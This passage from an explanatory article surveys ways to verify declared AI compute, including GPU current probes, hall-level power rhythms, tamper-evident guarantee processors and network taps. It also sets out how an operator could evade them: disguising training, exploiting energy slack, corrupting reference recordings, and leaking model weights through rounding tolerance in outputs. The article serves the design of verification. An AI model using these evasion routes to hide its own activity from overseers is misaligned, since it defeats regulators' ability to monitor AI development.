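The 97 per cent may not carry over to another building. In November Tom Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports that the version hardened against disguised workloads mistook every recording of a model processing its prompts for training. The ordinary version made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it missed one hidden training run. The two teams sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of these errors. A regulator would face similar differences, though, and could not have told from either classifier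 which result to expect.

### The rhythm of a whole hall

A probe on every GPU would be a lot of equipment to install and guard. One meter on the hall's main supply is far less intrusive, but it records all the GPUs together and much more slowly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out whether training would still be recognisable from such a meter's readings.

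GPUs that train one model together work in step, calculating and then exchanging results about once a second. Their power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange, so with thousands of GPUs, the power draw of the whole hall rises and falls in a regular rhythm. GPUs answering customers' questions don't produce this rhythm, because the questions arrive at random.

The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, and one that overheats can slow the rest for hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into N short, overlapping frames and measured how strong each frequency was in each frame. The program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

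V = (1/N) × [sum of L − sum of J].

Here L is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in its frame, and J is how far the path jumps in frequency from one frame to the next. A drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it with only small jumps. Random noise scores badly because no smooth path stays on strong frequencies for long.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, this test caught at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler test that expected a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent when the rhythm drifted moderately. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With averaging over a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent because the rises and falls in power largely cancelled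 out.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an honest operator would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues lowered the rate to about one false alarm in 1,000 days by adding up the evidence over time.

They also tried eight ways of hiding training, most at several strengths. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the program caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute periods. The most effective disguise they found hid 73 per cent of the periods. Over a full day, the program still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise. In nearly all of the other runs, the evidence was not building up, so watching for longer would not have helped.

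The disguises that worked best made training less efficient without slowing the GPUs down. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. The strongest disguise was at the low end of that range, and careful tuning reduced the extra compute to 81 per cent. Even with that tuning, Halden would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations to hide a run that should take 10^25. These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, and the extra compute needed at frontier scale could be quite different.

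A larger reservation is that all the power data were simulated. Published measurements support the simulation of training, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own simulation of inference and have not compared it with a real data centre. The false-alarm rate is only as reliable as that simulation. If real customer traffic were more regular than they assumed, honest halls would set off many more alarms. Large batches of inference can also produce regular power patterns, as can the circuits that regulate a GPU's power.

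The method also suits some rules better than others. If Halden had promised to run only inference, a training rhythm would be a good reason to send an inspector. But Halden has declared a training run, so the Inspectorate should expect that rhythm and would learn little from finding it.

### How much work a total can hide

For a limit on compute, the Inspectorate needs to know how much work the GPUs did, and total energy looks like the obvious measure. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers calculated how much undeclared work an energy reading could rule out. Over any period, the total is

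E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy each kind costs per operation, and E₀ the energy for everything else, such as idling and cooling. The meter gives the verifier E and the operator declares C₁. The verifier wants C₂, but it doesn't know r₁, r₂ or E₀.

These unknowns matter because the energy used per operation varies widely. On an NVIDIA A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some number formats need far more circuitry than others. Even within the format that the researchers assumed for declared work, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, so if the declared work used little energy, the operator can use the difference for other work.

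As a share of what the machine could do in the period, the hidden work that the meter cannot exclude is at most

h × (r_max − r_min)/r₂ + b,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work used and b is an allowance for uncertain idle power. Halden's declared work used 40 per cent of its capacity in November. Suppose its GPUs behaved like the A100 and any hidden work used the same number format as the declared work. The lowest cost for hidden operations in that format was 0.76 picojoules, so the limit is

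0.4 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.76 + 0.17 ≈ 0.75,

or 75 per cent of capacity. But only 60 per cent of capacity was unused in the first place. The meter has therefore told the Inspectorate nothing that it could not have worked out from the declaration and the number of GPUs.

In the worst case, where hidden work can use any format, Kimpson and colleagues put the upper bound on that work at 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared format, and the hardware runs some other formats faster. The formula assumes that every unknown favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice, so they also compared pairs of real runs that drew the same energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 times capacity. The true worst case for that machine lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and both figures are far too high for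 a verifier that wants to enforce a limit.

More information would make the limit much lower. If the verifier reran the declared work and measured the energy it used, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.34. If the verifier could also assume that hidden work resembled the AI model computations in the experiments, the limit would fall to 0.071, and a better estimate of idle power would lower it to 0.059. For Halden, 0.059 of November's capacity would be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold.

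That last figure depends on several conditions, and one of the most important is that the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips during the original run, which it cannot yet measure. Voltage changes with clock speed and affects how much energy the work uses, so without the clock speed, rerunning the work doesn't help and the limit stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but no method is ready for use.

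### A meter that no one can forge

The researchers state openly that the calculation assumes that the operator cannot forge the meter's readings and that the declared computation really ran. If either assumption is false, the operator could mislead the verifier without tampering with a chip.

The declaration matters because the formula treats C₁ as known. Suppose Halden declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations of inference but carries out only half of them. The Inspectorate will still set aside enough energy for all of them, and Halden can use the leftover energy for training. A power meter cannot detect this by itself, so the Inspectorate would have to confirm the declared work another way, such as by recomputing a sample of it.

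It is more reasonable to assume that the meter is trustworthy, since the Inspectorate can buy, seal and inspect its own instrument. But someone else controls the meter's surroundings, much as with the seismometers that treaty engineers set in concrete. The meter accurately measures the current that passes through it, and whether that current represents the GPUs' activity depends on where the meter is installed.

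In the study of whole halls, the operator controls everything behind the meter, including the equipment that delivers the power. Some data centres may have good reasons to install energy storage there, because the electricity grid copes badly when the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together. Large enough storage would keep the reading at an entrance meter flat whatever the GPUs were doing. Kimpson and colleagues did not include this in their simulation, but they suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, where the fluctuations would be visible again. If the storage were inside the racks, the second meter would have to go there too, and the Inspectorate would lose some of the convenience of a single meter at the entrance.

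A probe close to the chip can also miss some of the current. The one in Kimpson's November study was clamped to the GPU's separate power cable, so it missed the current that a GPU draws through its slot in the server. That type of probe responds only to changes in current, so it can help identify a workload but cannot measure the total energy the workload used. A verifier that wanted to do both would need two instruments.

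The Inspectorate and Halden will probably have to negotiate how close a probe can get to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their approach to need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. They also cite research in which similar physical signals revealed the structure and even the weights of AI models. Halden could reasonably object to a probe that might leak its trade secrets, and would more readily accept a slow meter at the entrance. The Inspectorate would prefer a probe near the chip because it leaves less room for Halden's equipment in between.

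The researchers measured the A100's energy use with the chip's own counter, which was sensible in a laboratory where nobody was cheating. A meter on the power supply would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, so they expect the limit on hidden work to be even looser outside the laboratory.

### A recording of permitted work

Halden's declaration can name the exact programs it will run as well as the number of operations. The Inspectorate can then record the probe readings those programs produce and treat any others as suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* listed this idea among several that had received little attention, and Kimpson's November study tried it on one H200.

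Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The permitted work consisted of a small language model processing prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU idling. A program learned the patterns of this work and set an alarm threshold from separate recordings of it, without any examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training in a day of permitted work, the program detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

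Those results are remarkable, but the false alarms are harder to judge. There was one in 8.8 hours, and the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour, so the data are compatible with as many as six an hour during text generation. Even one every 8.8 hours would give Halden's 10,000 GPUs more than 1,100 an hour, so the Inspectorate would need a way to combine alarms before sending anyone to look.

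An alarm also shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. The program was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during harmless non-AI work that nobody had declared. Such alarms are acceptable if the rules require operators to declare everything, but a real company might serve dozens of models, and each would have to be included in the recording. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list.

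The recording is now the input that an operator would want to falsify. It has to come from Halden's chips, while Halden controls what they are doing. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong, and found that some errors are obvious and others are not:

- When the recording left out idle time altogether, the program was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. Any inspector would notice that.
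- When idle time was missing from the part the program learned from but present in the part that set its threshold, the threshold rose. The program then missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm at all.
- When the recording contained a small amount of training, the program could also miss hidden training while staying quiet during permitted work.

A monitor that flags nothing is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour, because the cause could be an honest operator or a bad recording. The second case above could be an inspector's innocent mistake. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with work that the verifier knows to be training. The working version flagged all of this work, while the version that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17 per cent. But a monitor can pass this test and still miss a better-hidden run, so some of the test runs should be as hard to detect as the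 runs the Inspectorate is worried about.

The recording should also cover several days. In a rough check, references taken from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. Above all, Kimpson says, the verifier has to witness the recording under conditions in which the operator cannot train. This is a much smaller task than watching Halden all year, since it takes days and can be done on a few machines. But the original problem remains, because the Inspectorate still has to know what a GPU is really doing during the recording.

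### The golden warhead

Kimpson compares this to a difficulty in nuclear disarmament. Treaties between the United States and Russia have counted missiles and bombers, not warheads. Yan and Glaser (2015) explain in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a future treaty might limit warheads themselves, and that inspectors would then have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works.

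*The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, an earlier version of Yan and Glaser's review, describes two approaches to verifying warheads. Inspectors can check for general attributes, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium, or they can record the radiation from one warhead as a template and compare other warheads of that type with it. The attribute approach resembles a classifier that looks for signs of training, and the template approach resembles Kimpson's recording of permitted work. Experts generally consider templates harder to cheat, but Yan and Glaser write that the "most fundamental challenge" of using them is proving that the reference warhead is authentic.

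Better instruments do not help with this. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) fired a beam of high-energy photons through stand-ins for warheads. Their detectors could distinguish uranium from a carefully matched amount of lead, while a foil of secret composition hid the details of the design. The technique worked very well for telling whether two objects were alike, but how to establish an authentic template in the first place remained, in their words, "an open question".

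Reviewers at Sandia made the same point about a rival method from Princeton. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, notes that repeated measurements could make inspectors almost certain that a country's declared warheads were all identical, even if all of them were empty containers. Similarly, Halden's current could match the reference perfectly every hour if Halden had been training when the Inspectorate recorded the reference.

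The usual proposal is to choose the reference, sometimes called the "golden warhead", at random from missiles on active duty. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an unannounced visit to a launch site. Using active-duty missiles is persuasive because a country that put fakes on them would weaken its own defences. Inspectors would then have to guard the chosen warhead, or the recording of it, for as long as they used it.

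The Inspectorate could also arrive without notice and record a few randomly chosen GPUs while they served real customers. This would prove less than it does for warheads. A missile needs a real warhead to do its job, but a GPU can answer customers' questions and train a model in the time left over, so a recording made during real use could include training. Halden might also replace its models every few months and need a new recording each time, whereas a warhead design can stay in service for decades.

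The verifier could instead record the permitted programs on its own hardware, an option Kimpson attributes to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Halden could not then insert anything into the recording, although it would still have to supply the right programs. The comparison would work only if different chips produced similar enough patterns. The October study of hidden compute is somewhat encouraging, because the energy use of several A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent. But Kimpson's alarm relies on much finer details of the current, and the recordings of those details all came from a single H200.

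## Controlling everything that enters and leaves the hardware

A current probe shows how hard a GPU is working but not what data it is processing. Some researchers would instead monitor every path by which data and instructions reach the hardware, so that Halden could not feed it anything without leaving a record. They disagree on whether to seal a monitor in with each AI chip or put one where the cables leave the data centre.

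### A processor that watches the chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose sealing an AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" in a box that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read some of the chip's internal state. Like Sandia's arms-control enclosures, the box would erase its signing key if someone broke in. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

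Halden's driver could no longer alter readings before anything signed them, because the guarantee processor would take, check and sign them inside the box.

Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls a monitor on the data path an "interlock". An interlock doesn't depend on the GPU being trustworthy. If the GPU is supposed to have multiplied two tables of numbers, the guarantee processor can repeat a random part of the calculation and compare the results. A Blackwell GPU spreads its arithmetic over 192 units, and Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor about as fast as one of these units, which could recheck roughly 0.5 per cent of the work. The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the box and controls who gets the keys, so it can track which other boxes can read the data.

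The boxes can pool their records to support a claim about a whole training run. They could confirm that training a model took fewer than 10^25 operations without revealing the exact number or anything about the model. They could also confirm that Halden ran a required safety test on the model.

### Data that comes from outside the box

The guarantee processor can record that a file came in and hash it, but it cannot determine where the file came from. This could undermine a limit on compute, because the file might contain the results of earlier training, and a new run could build on them while its compute count starts at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest two remedies. An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and vouch for its hash. Alternatively, the rules could restrict a run to files whose hashes were publicly recorded months earlier.

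If the limit is 10^26 operations per run and the delay is three months, a developer who wanted to put 10^27 operations into one model would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which adds 27 months to the computing time. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without delay, but the boxes would keep a running total of them.

The delay is an unusual remedy because it requires proof only of a file's age, not of its contents. It is also crude, because a company that wanted to train on last week's news would have to wait like everyone else, and a patient government might accept the 27 months. A file's age is irrelevant to a rule about licensed books, so only the auditor would help enforce one.

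The guarantee processor also cannot detect what happens to the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws. The computation looks the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The guarantee processor's own inputs may also be unreliable. A version on the server's network card would be the easiest for outsiders to add to existing machines, but it would read the GPU's memory through other components on the board. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify those readings. Putting the processor on the GPU chip itself would make its inputs harder to falsify, but only the chipmaker could do that. The processor would also have to monitor more data, since an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and at most 128 over the connection that leads to the wider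 network.

### How strong the box must be, and how soon

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best enclosures available today, although they find it hard to estimate what defeating each one would cost. When they wrote, only four products had the highest rating under the main US standard for cryptographic hardware, and those protect small security processors. A single Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure would need openings for air or pipes for coolant, each of which is a possible way in.

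Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians would have to either open the boxes to replace broken GPUs or leave them inside and rely on spares installed from the start.

A treaty that relied on inspections could use a weaker box that only has to show signs of tampering, because an operator who wants to cheat secretly would risk being caught at the next inspection. The box has to disable the chip only if the parties expect it to stop an operator who is willing to break the rules openly.

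In April 2025, the designers aimed to have the technology ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction. They estimated that a version that fits existing hardware easily would take two to four years. They estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years for a version built into the chips, measured from when the chipmaker starts serious work to when older chips no longer matter for frontier training. To have the built-in version ready by the 2027 goal, the chipmaker would have had to start by early 2024, before the designers published their estimate. If a chipmaker started in January 2027, that version would be ready between late 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues concede that critics who think this is too slow may be right.

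### Taps at the edge of the data centre

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the GPUs as they are and putting network taps, which copy passing traffic, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use these taps.

The main attraction of this approach is that the operator and the verifier never have to trust the same chip, which rival states would find very hard to agree on. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon. Such a change is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control engineers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides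 trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Suppose a customer in Lisbon asks Halden's model a question on 3 November. The two papers together describe what would happen to it:

1. The question enters through a tapped cable and the model's answer leaves the same way. To the tap, both are just part of a stream of bytes.
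2. A device beside the tap overwrites spare fields in the packets' address labels and sends the packets on at fixed times, so that neither the labels nor the timing can carry a hidden message.
3. The tap hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends only the hashes to the Inspectorate. Halden keeps the originals.
4. An optical splitter gives Halden a copy of everything the tap sends out. Halden computes the same hashes itself and confirms that the tap has leaked nothing else.
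5. Weeks or years later, the Inspectorate picks some hashes at random and demands the originals.
6. Halden feeds the originals into a small group of isolated computers in its own building, along with a description of the model and software it used. The computers check the originals against the hashes and rerun the computation.
7. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict to both sides.

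Halden has to commit to its traffic before it knows which parts the Inspectorate will check. If it plans to lie about November, it needs a false account that is consistent with every hash. The Inspectorate can also recheck old records with better software, so Halden would have to anticipate future tests.

The isolated computers would be of at least three kinds, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers and share little code, because a flaw common to all three would defeat the comparison. Rerunning a large model requires fast GPUs, which nobody can fully trust, so each party would pair them with a small, simple computer of its own. That computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer Halden has declared, so a corrupted GPU can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

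The check can fail in three ways. If Halden cannot produce an original that matches the hash, it has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different result, Halden may have lied about the computation, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three kinds of computer produce different results, they release no verdict and both sides investigate.

Cankaya admits that a mismatch alone does not show what caused it. If the Inspectorate excuses every mismatch as a malfunction, a cheat can use the same excuse, but if it treats every one as a violation, false accusations will soon cause the agreement to collapse. The parties would have to test the system in advance to learn which errors are normal, and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

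### What could still leak

The taps are meant to stop Halden from getting a secretly trained model out of the cluster or serving it to customers unnoticed. They do not stop Halden from training the model inside the cluster. How well they work depends on how much information can get past them.

The largest leak in the estimates of Cankaya and colleagues comes from the model's own answers. An operator could use the tolerance for rounding differences in reruns to carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could then leak

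200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, an operator could get a one-terabyte model out of the building in a little over two days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU runs inference at full speed and the operator controls all the outputs, but it would defeat the purpose of the taps. The remedy is to make reruns reproduce the original outputs exactly. Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which inference gives identical results under fixed conditions, apparently with little loss of speed, so this leak may well be fixable.

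The remaining leaks are much smaller. Halden could send signals by faking equipment failures, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Radio waves and power lines could carry data faster, and Cankaya would use filters, shielding and jammers to hold them below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking the one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short message, such as the answer to one valuable research question, would still get through in seconds.

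Leaks to the verifier need a much stricter limit, because the isolated computers handle Halden's weights and its customers' data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits of these could matter. A malicious verifier could leak one bit each time it deliberately made its computer fail, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to allow.

The controls on incoming data are looser. The tap hashes every byte, so Halden can't later swap a file or deny that it arrived. But Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on hidden messages going in, because customers' questions and pictures can contain almost anything. The hashes also can't show whether the books Halden brings in are licensed.

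Training is harder to tap than inference, where the tapped perimeter could enclose as few as several hundred GPUs. A training perimeter might have to enclose every GPU in the run, or else the taps would have to handle the much faster traffic between GPUs.

Nobody has yet built the device that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet labels at that higher speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

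### Six layers of evidence

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere recommend using several kinds of monitoring at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they describe six "largely independent" layers: security features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power probes, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

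Suppose Halden hides a training run behind false declarations of inference. The declared traffic has to produce the right answers when the Inspectorate reruns it. The power readings and chip logs have to fit the declared amount of inference. The engineers who set up the run have to keep quiet and give matching answers in interviews. Each correction to the story creates another record that has to agree with it. For example, if Halden declares extra inference to explain the extra power, it also needs extra traffic, but it committed to its traffic weeks ago.

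If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching Halden, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.5)^3 = 87.5 per cent.

If there is also a 30 per cent chance that Halden has found a single weakness that defeats all three layers, the figure falls to 0.7 × 87.5, or about 61 per cent. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 70 per cent.

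Several of the six layers share weaknesses. The chips' own logs and the computers that analyse the tapped data might depend on processors from the same manufacturer, so one stolen key could undermine both. Taps and power probes both need an accurate declaration to compare their readings with. They would also sit in the same building, where one corrupt maintenance crew could reach them all. A government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also coach the people the verifier interviews.

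A company can sustain a large deception even without a government behind it. Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. Although the deception eventually came out, the case is a good reason not to rely on the staff layers alone.

The RAND report also points out an overlap between the layers. Chips that refuse to run forbidden work could solve the problem of secret data centres only if someone first found the chip factories and older clusters that lack this feature, probably with satellite pictures and intelligence, so this layer depends partly on the others.

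Layers that share no weakness can still leave a gap if they all cover the same task. The RAND report divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no secret data centres. A sensible cheat picks the task at which the verifier is worst. If the Inspectorate would catch 99 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of secret data centres, Halden should build a secret one, and its chance of being caught would be 20 per cent however many more taps were installed in the declared hall.

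Some layers are also much closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes could start almost at once. Built-in chip security could eventually reveal the most about a computation, but its record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Software cannot always repair such flaws, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the RAND report. If a tap or probe is faulty, however, a verifier can replace it without removing the GPU.

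### The regress objection

Every safeguard in these designs depends on something it cannot check. The tap needs to be on the right cable, and the camera that monitors the tap needs a view that hasn't been faked. The person who watches the camera feed might take a bribe. If input spoofing is a problem for AI chips, a sceptic can fairly ask why it isn't also a problem for each added device, and at what point no further safeguard is needed.

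One option is to end the chain of checks at simple parts. The most basic optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It has no memory or software, so it cannot work correctly during an inspection and incorrectly afterwards. Both sides can examine it under a microscope, or remove it without notice and take it to a laboratory.

This works for the splitter but not for the whole tap, because the component that turns the light into bits contains a complicated processor. Cankaya's solution is to let the Inspectorate and Halden each read their own copy of the light with their own equipment, so that each has to trust only its own chips. This is much easier than trusting a shared chip, but it is not trivial, because even a government can struggle to secure its own hardware. Cankaya therefore keeps the most sensitive parts as small as possible.

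Joint inspection helps because the two sides look for different faults. Halden checks that the tap is not a spying device, while the Inspectorate checks that it misses nothing. The RAND report suggests that the two sides agree on one simple, published design, watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. Inspectors can be corrupt, so Cankaya would use teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another.

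Random selection makes it hard to prepare for an inspection. Halden could build one flawless tap for show, but it would not know which of its taps the inspectors were going to dismantle. The choice itself then has to be beyond either side's control, and for this there is an exact solution. In the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use for overwriting packet labels, each side picks a string of random bits and commits to it, for example by publishing a hash. Both then reveal their strings, a and b, and combine them:

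r = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If Halden's string is 1011 and the Inspectorate's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one of the strings was truly random, so is the result, whatever the other side chose. Each side needs to trust only its own string.

The objection is right that no device can guarantee its own inputs, and adding more electronics does not change this. But the sequence does not have to go on for ever. At each step, something that Halden controls and can secretly alter can be replaced by something smaller that the Inspectorate can examine. The Inspectorate also needs only one clear detection, so a secret cheat has to fool every guard every time. Cankaya notes that a cheating state has an important advantage too, because it could rehearse on copies of the equipment until it had a method that worked reliably.

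### Chips and wires that nobody declared

The last claim in the sequence is that no other cable, transmitter or power line carries data in or out of the building. Neither the sealed boxes nor the taps can confirm this, so someone has to walk round the site, trace the cables, measure radio signals and control who enters. Cankaya treats this physical security as a precondition and has not yet worked out how to install the equipment safely or supply it with power. Still, a determined team can search the whole building, since it has a limited number of walls and cables.

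Searching a country for unregistered chips is a much larger job. A tap produces no hashes for a data centre the verifier does not know about, and Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover undeclared chips. The RAND report proposes tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Petrie and colleagues propose international monitors at every relevant chip factory and a database of all powerful AI chips, but they still expect some actors to obtain chips outside the system. They think hardware guarantees can govern only the largest projects.

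What counts as a large project will also change. Chips are getting faster and algorithms more efficient, so a hidden cluster that is too small to matter today could train a dangerous model in a few years. The RAND report accepts that verification cannot prevent this indefinitely. A new register would also start with a backlog, since NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate the report cites. To find those chips, officials would have to rely on old sales records and whatever the current owners chose to tell them.

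## Is the input the weakest point?

Finding a hidden data centre has little to do with false inputs, so it is fair to ask how much attention input spoofing deserves. The case for treating it as the main weakness of hardware attestation goes like this:

1. Attestation vouches for a chip's identity and the code it loaded, and for nothing else.
2. AI regulators want to know about the world: where chips are, how much computing they have done and what they have trained.
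3. The operator controls the files, cables and software that connect the world to the chip.
4. Supplying a false input is cheaper than breaking the hardware.
5. So an operator who wants to cheat will do it through the input.

The claim that the input is the weakest point is about right for usage readings from chips the operator owns. It is mostly wrong about location, and in a treaty between rivals, undeclared chips are probably a bigger weakness.

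### How far the premises hold

The first premise needs only a small correction, because an approved program can also sign a hash of its data, whether or not the data are true. Replacing hardware attestation with cryptographic proofs would not close this gap. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 research in which an operator could cheaply pass a zero-knowledge proof of inference with a "hollow" model.

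Some rules need fewer facts about the world than others. Ansari describes a RAND proposal for a GPU that drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The Chip Inspectorate could enforce such a rule by checking that Halden Compute's GPUs run the right firmware, which attestation does well. But the decision whether to renew the licence will usually depend on where the GPUs are or what Halden is doing with them.

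The claim that the operator controls the link to the world is the easiest to dispute. Physics limits what Halden can do in a location check, and the Inspectorate can use its own power probe. Many developers rent their chips, and Ansari points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, so a regulator could get these figures from the cloud company, which may have no interest in protecting the developer.

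A developer could get round those records without falsifying any of them. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been trained in 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. If different providers hosted the runs, each would report its share accurately, and a regulator would have to combine their records to see the total.

As for cost, editing an unprotected reading is almost free. But the TEE.fail attack on processors was cheap too, so the saving would hardly influence Halden. The chance of getting caught matters much more. If Halden cares only about money, it will cheat when

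g > a + qF,

where g is what it gains, a is the cost of the deception, q is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. Suppose the gain is $50 million and the fine is $200 million. If editing the readings costs nothing and carries a 1 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is $2 million and cheating pays. A second source of evidence that raised the chance to 30 per cent would bring the expected fine to $60 million. Editing would still cost nothing, but Halden would be foolish to do it.

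### Chips that never sign anything

Halden doesn't have to spoof the inputs to an attested GPU if it can use one that the Inspectorate doesn't know about. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If the report is right, nobody needed to fake a reading, because no regulator was collecting readings from those chips.

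Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that treaty enforcement would fail first at finding existing chips that someone has hidden. A treaty body also has to keep monitored chips within the rules and track new ones. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the limit on training falls, because a smaller site is then enough to exceed it. Monitoring a known chip becomes more expensive to organise but not fundamentally harder.

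By one count, there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might still be untraced. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. In its test, one classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container with no distinctive external features.

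These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They also caution that the satellite figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. A secret site with 10,000 GPUs, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^24 operations in about three days.

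This objection is serious for a treaty but weaker for a company under domestic law. Halden would need to buy a second set of GPUs, power them and keep the staff quiet, whereas it already controls the software that reports on the first set.

### Trust in the manufacturer

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs for AI governance is that outsiders cannot audit the hardware. Anyone who can certify keys for a manufacturer could produce valid reports about any software without having a chip. Letting an auditor into the factory would help the auditor, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor instead.

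Current practice is not very reassuring. Security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* often recommended a separate region on the chip used only for security, but leading AI chips lacked one when the report came out in July 2025. NVIDIA also had no bug bounty programme at the time.

Rival states would find it even harder to trust attestation. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have to trust keys certified by American companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might have to trust Huawei, which is also developing confidential computing for AI chips. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable.

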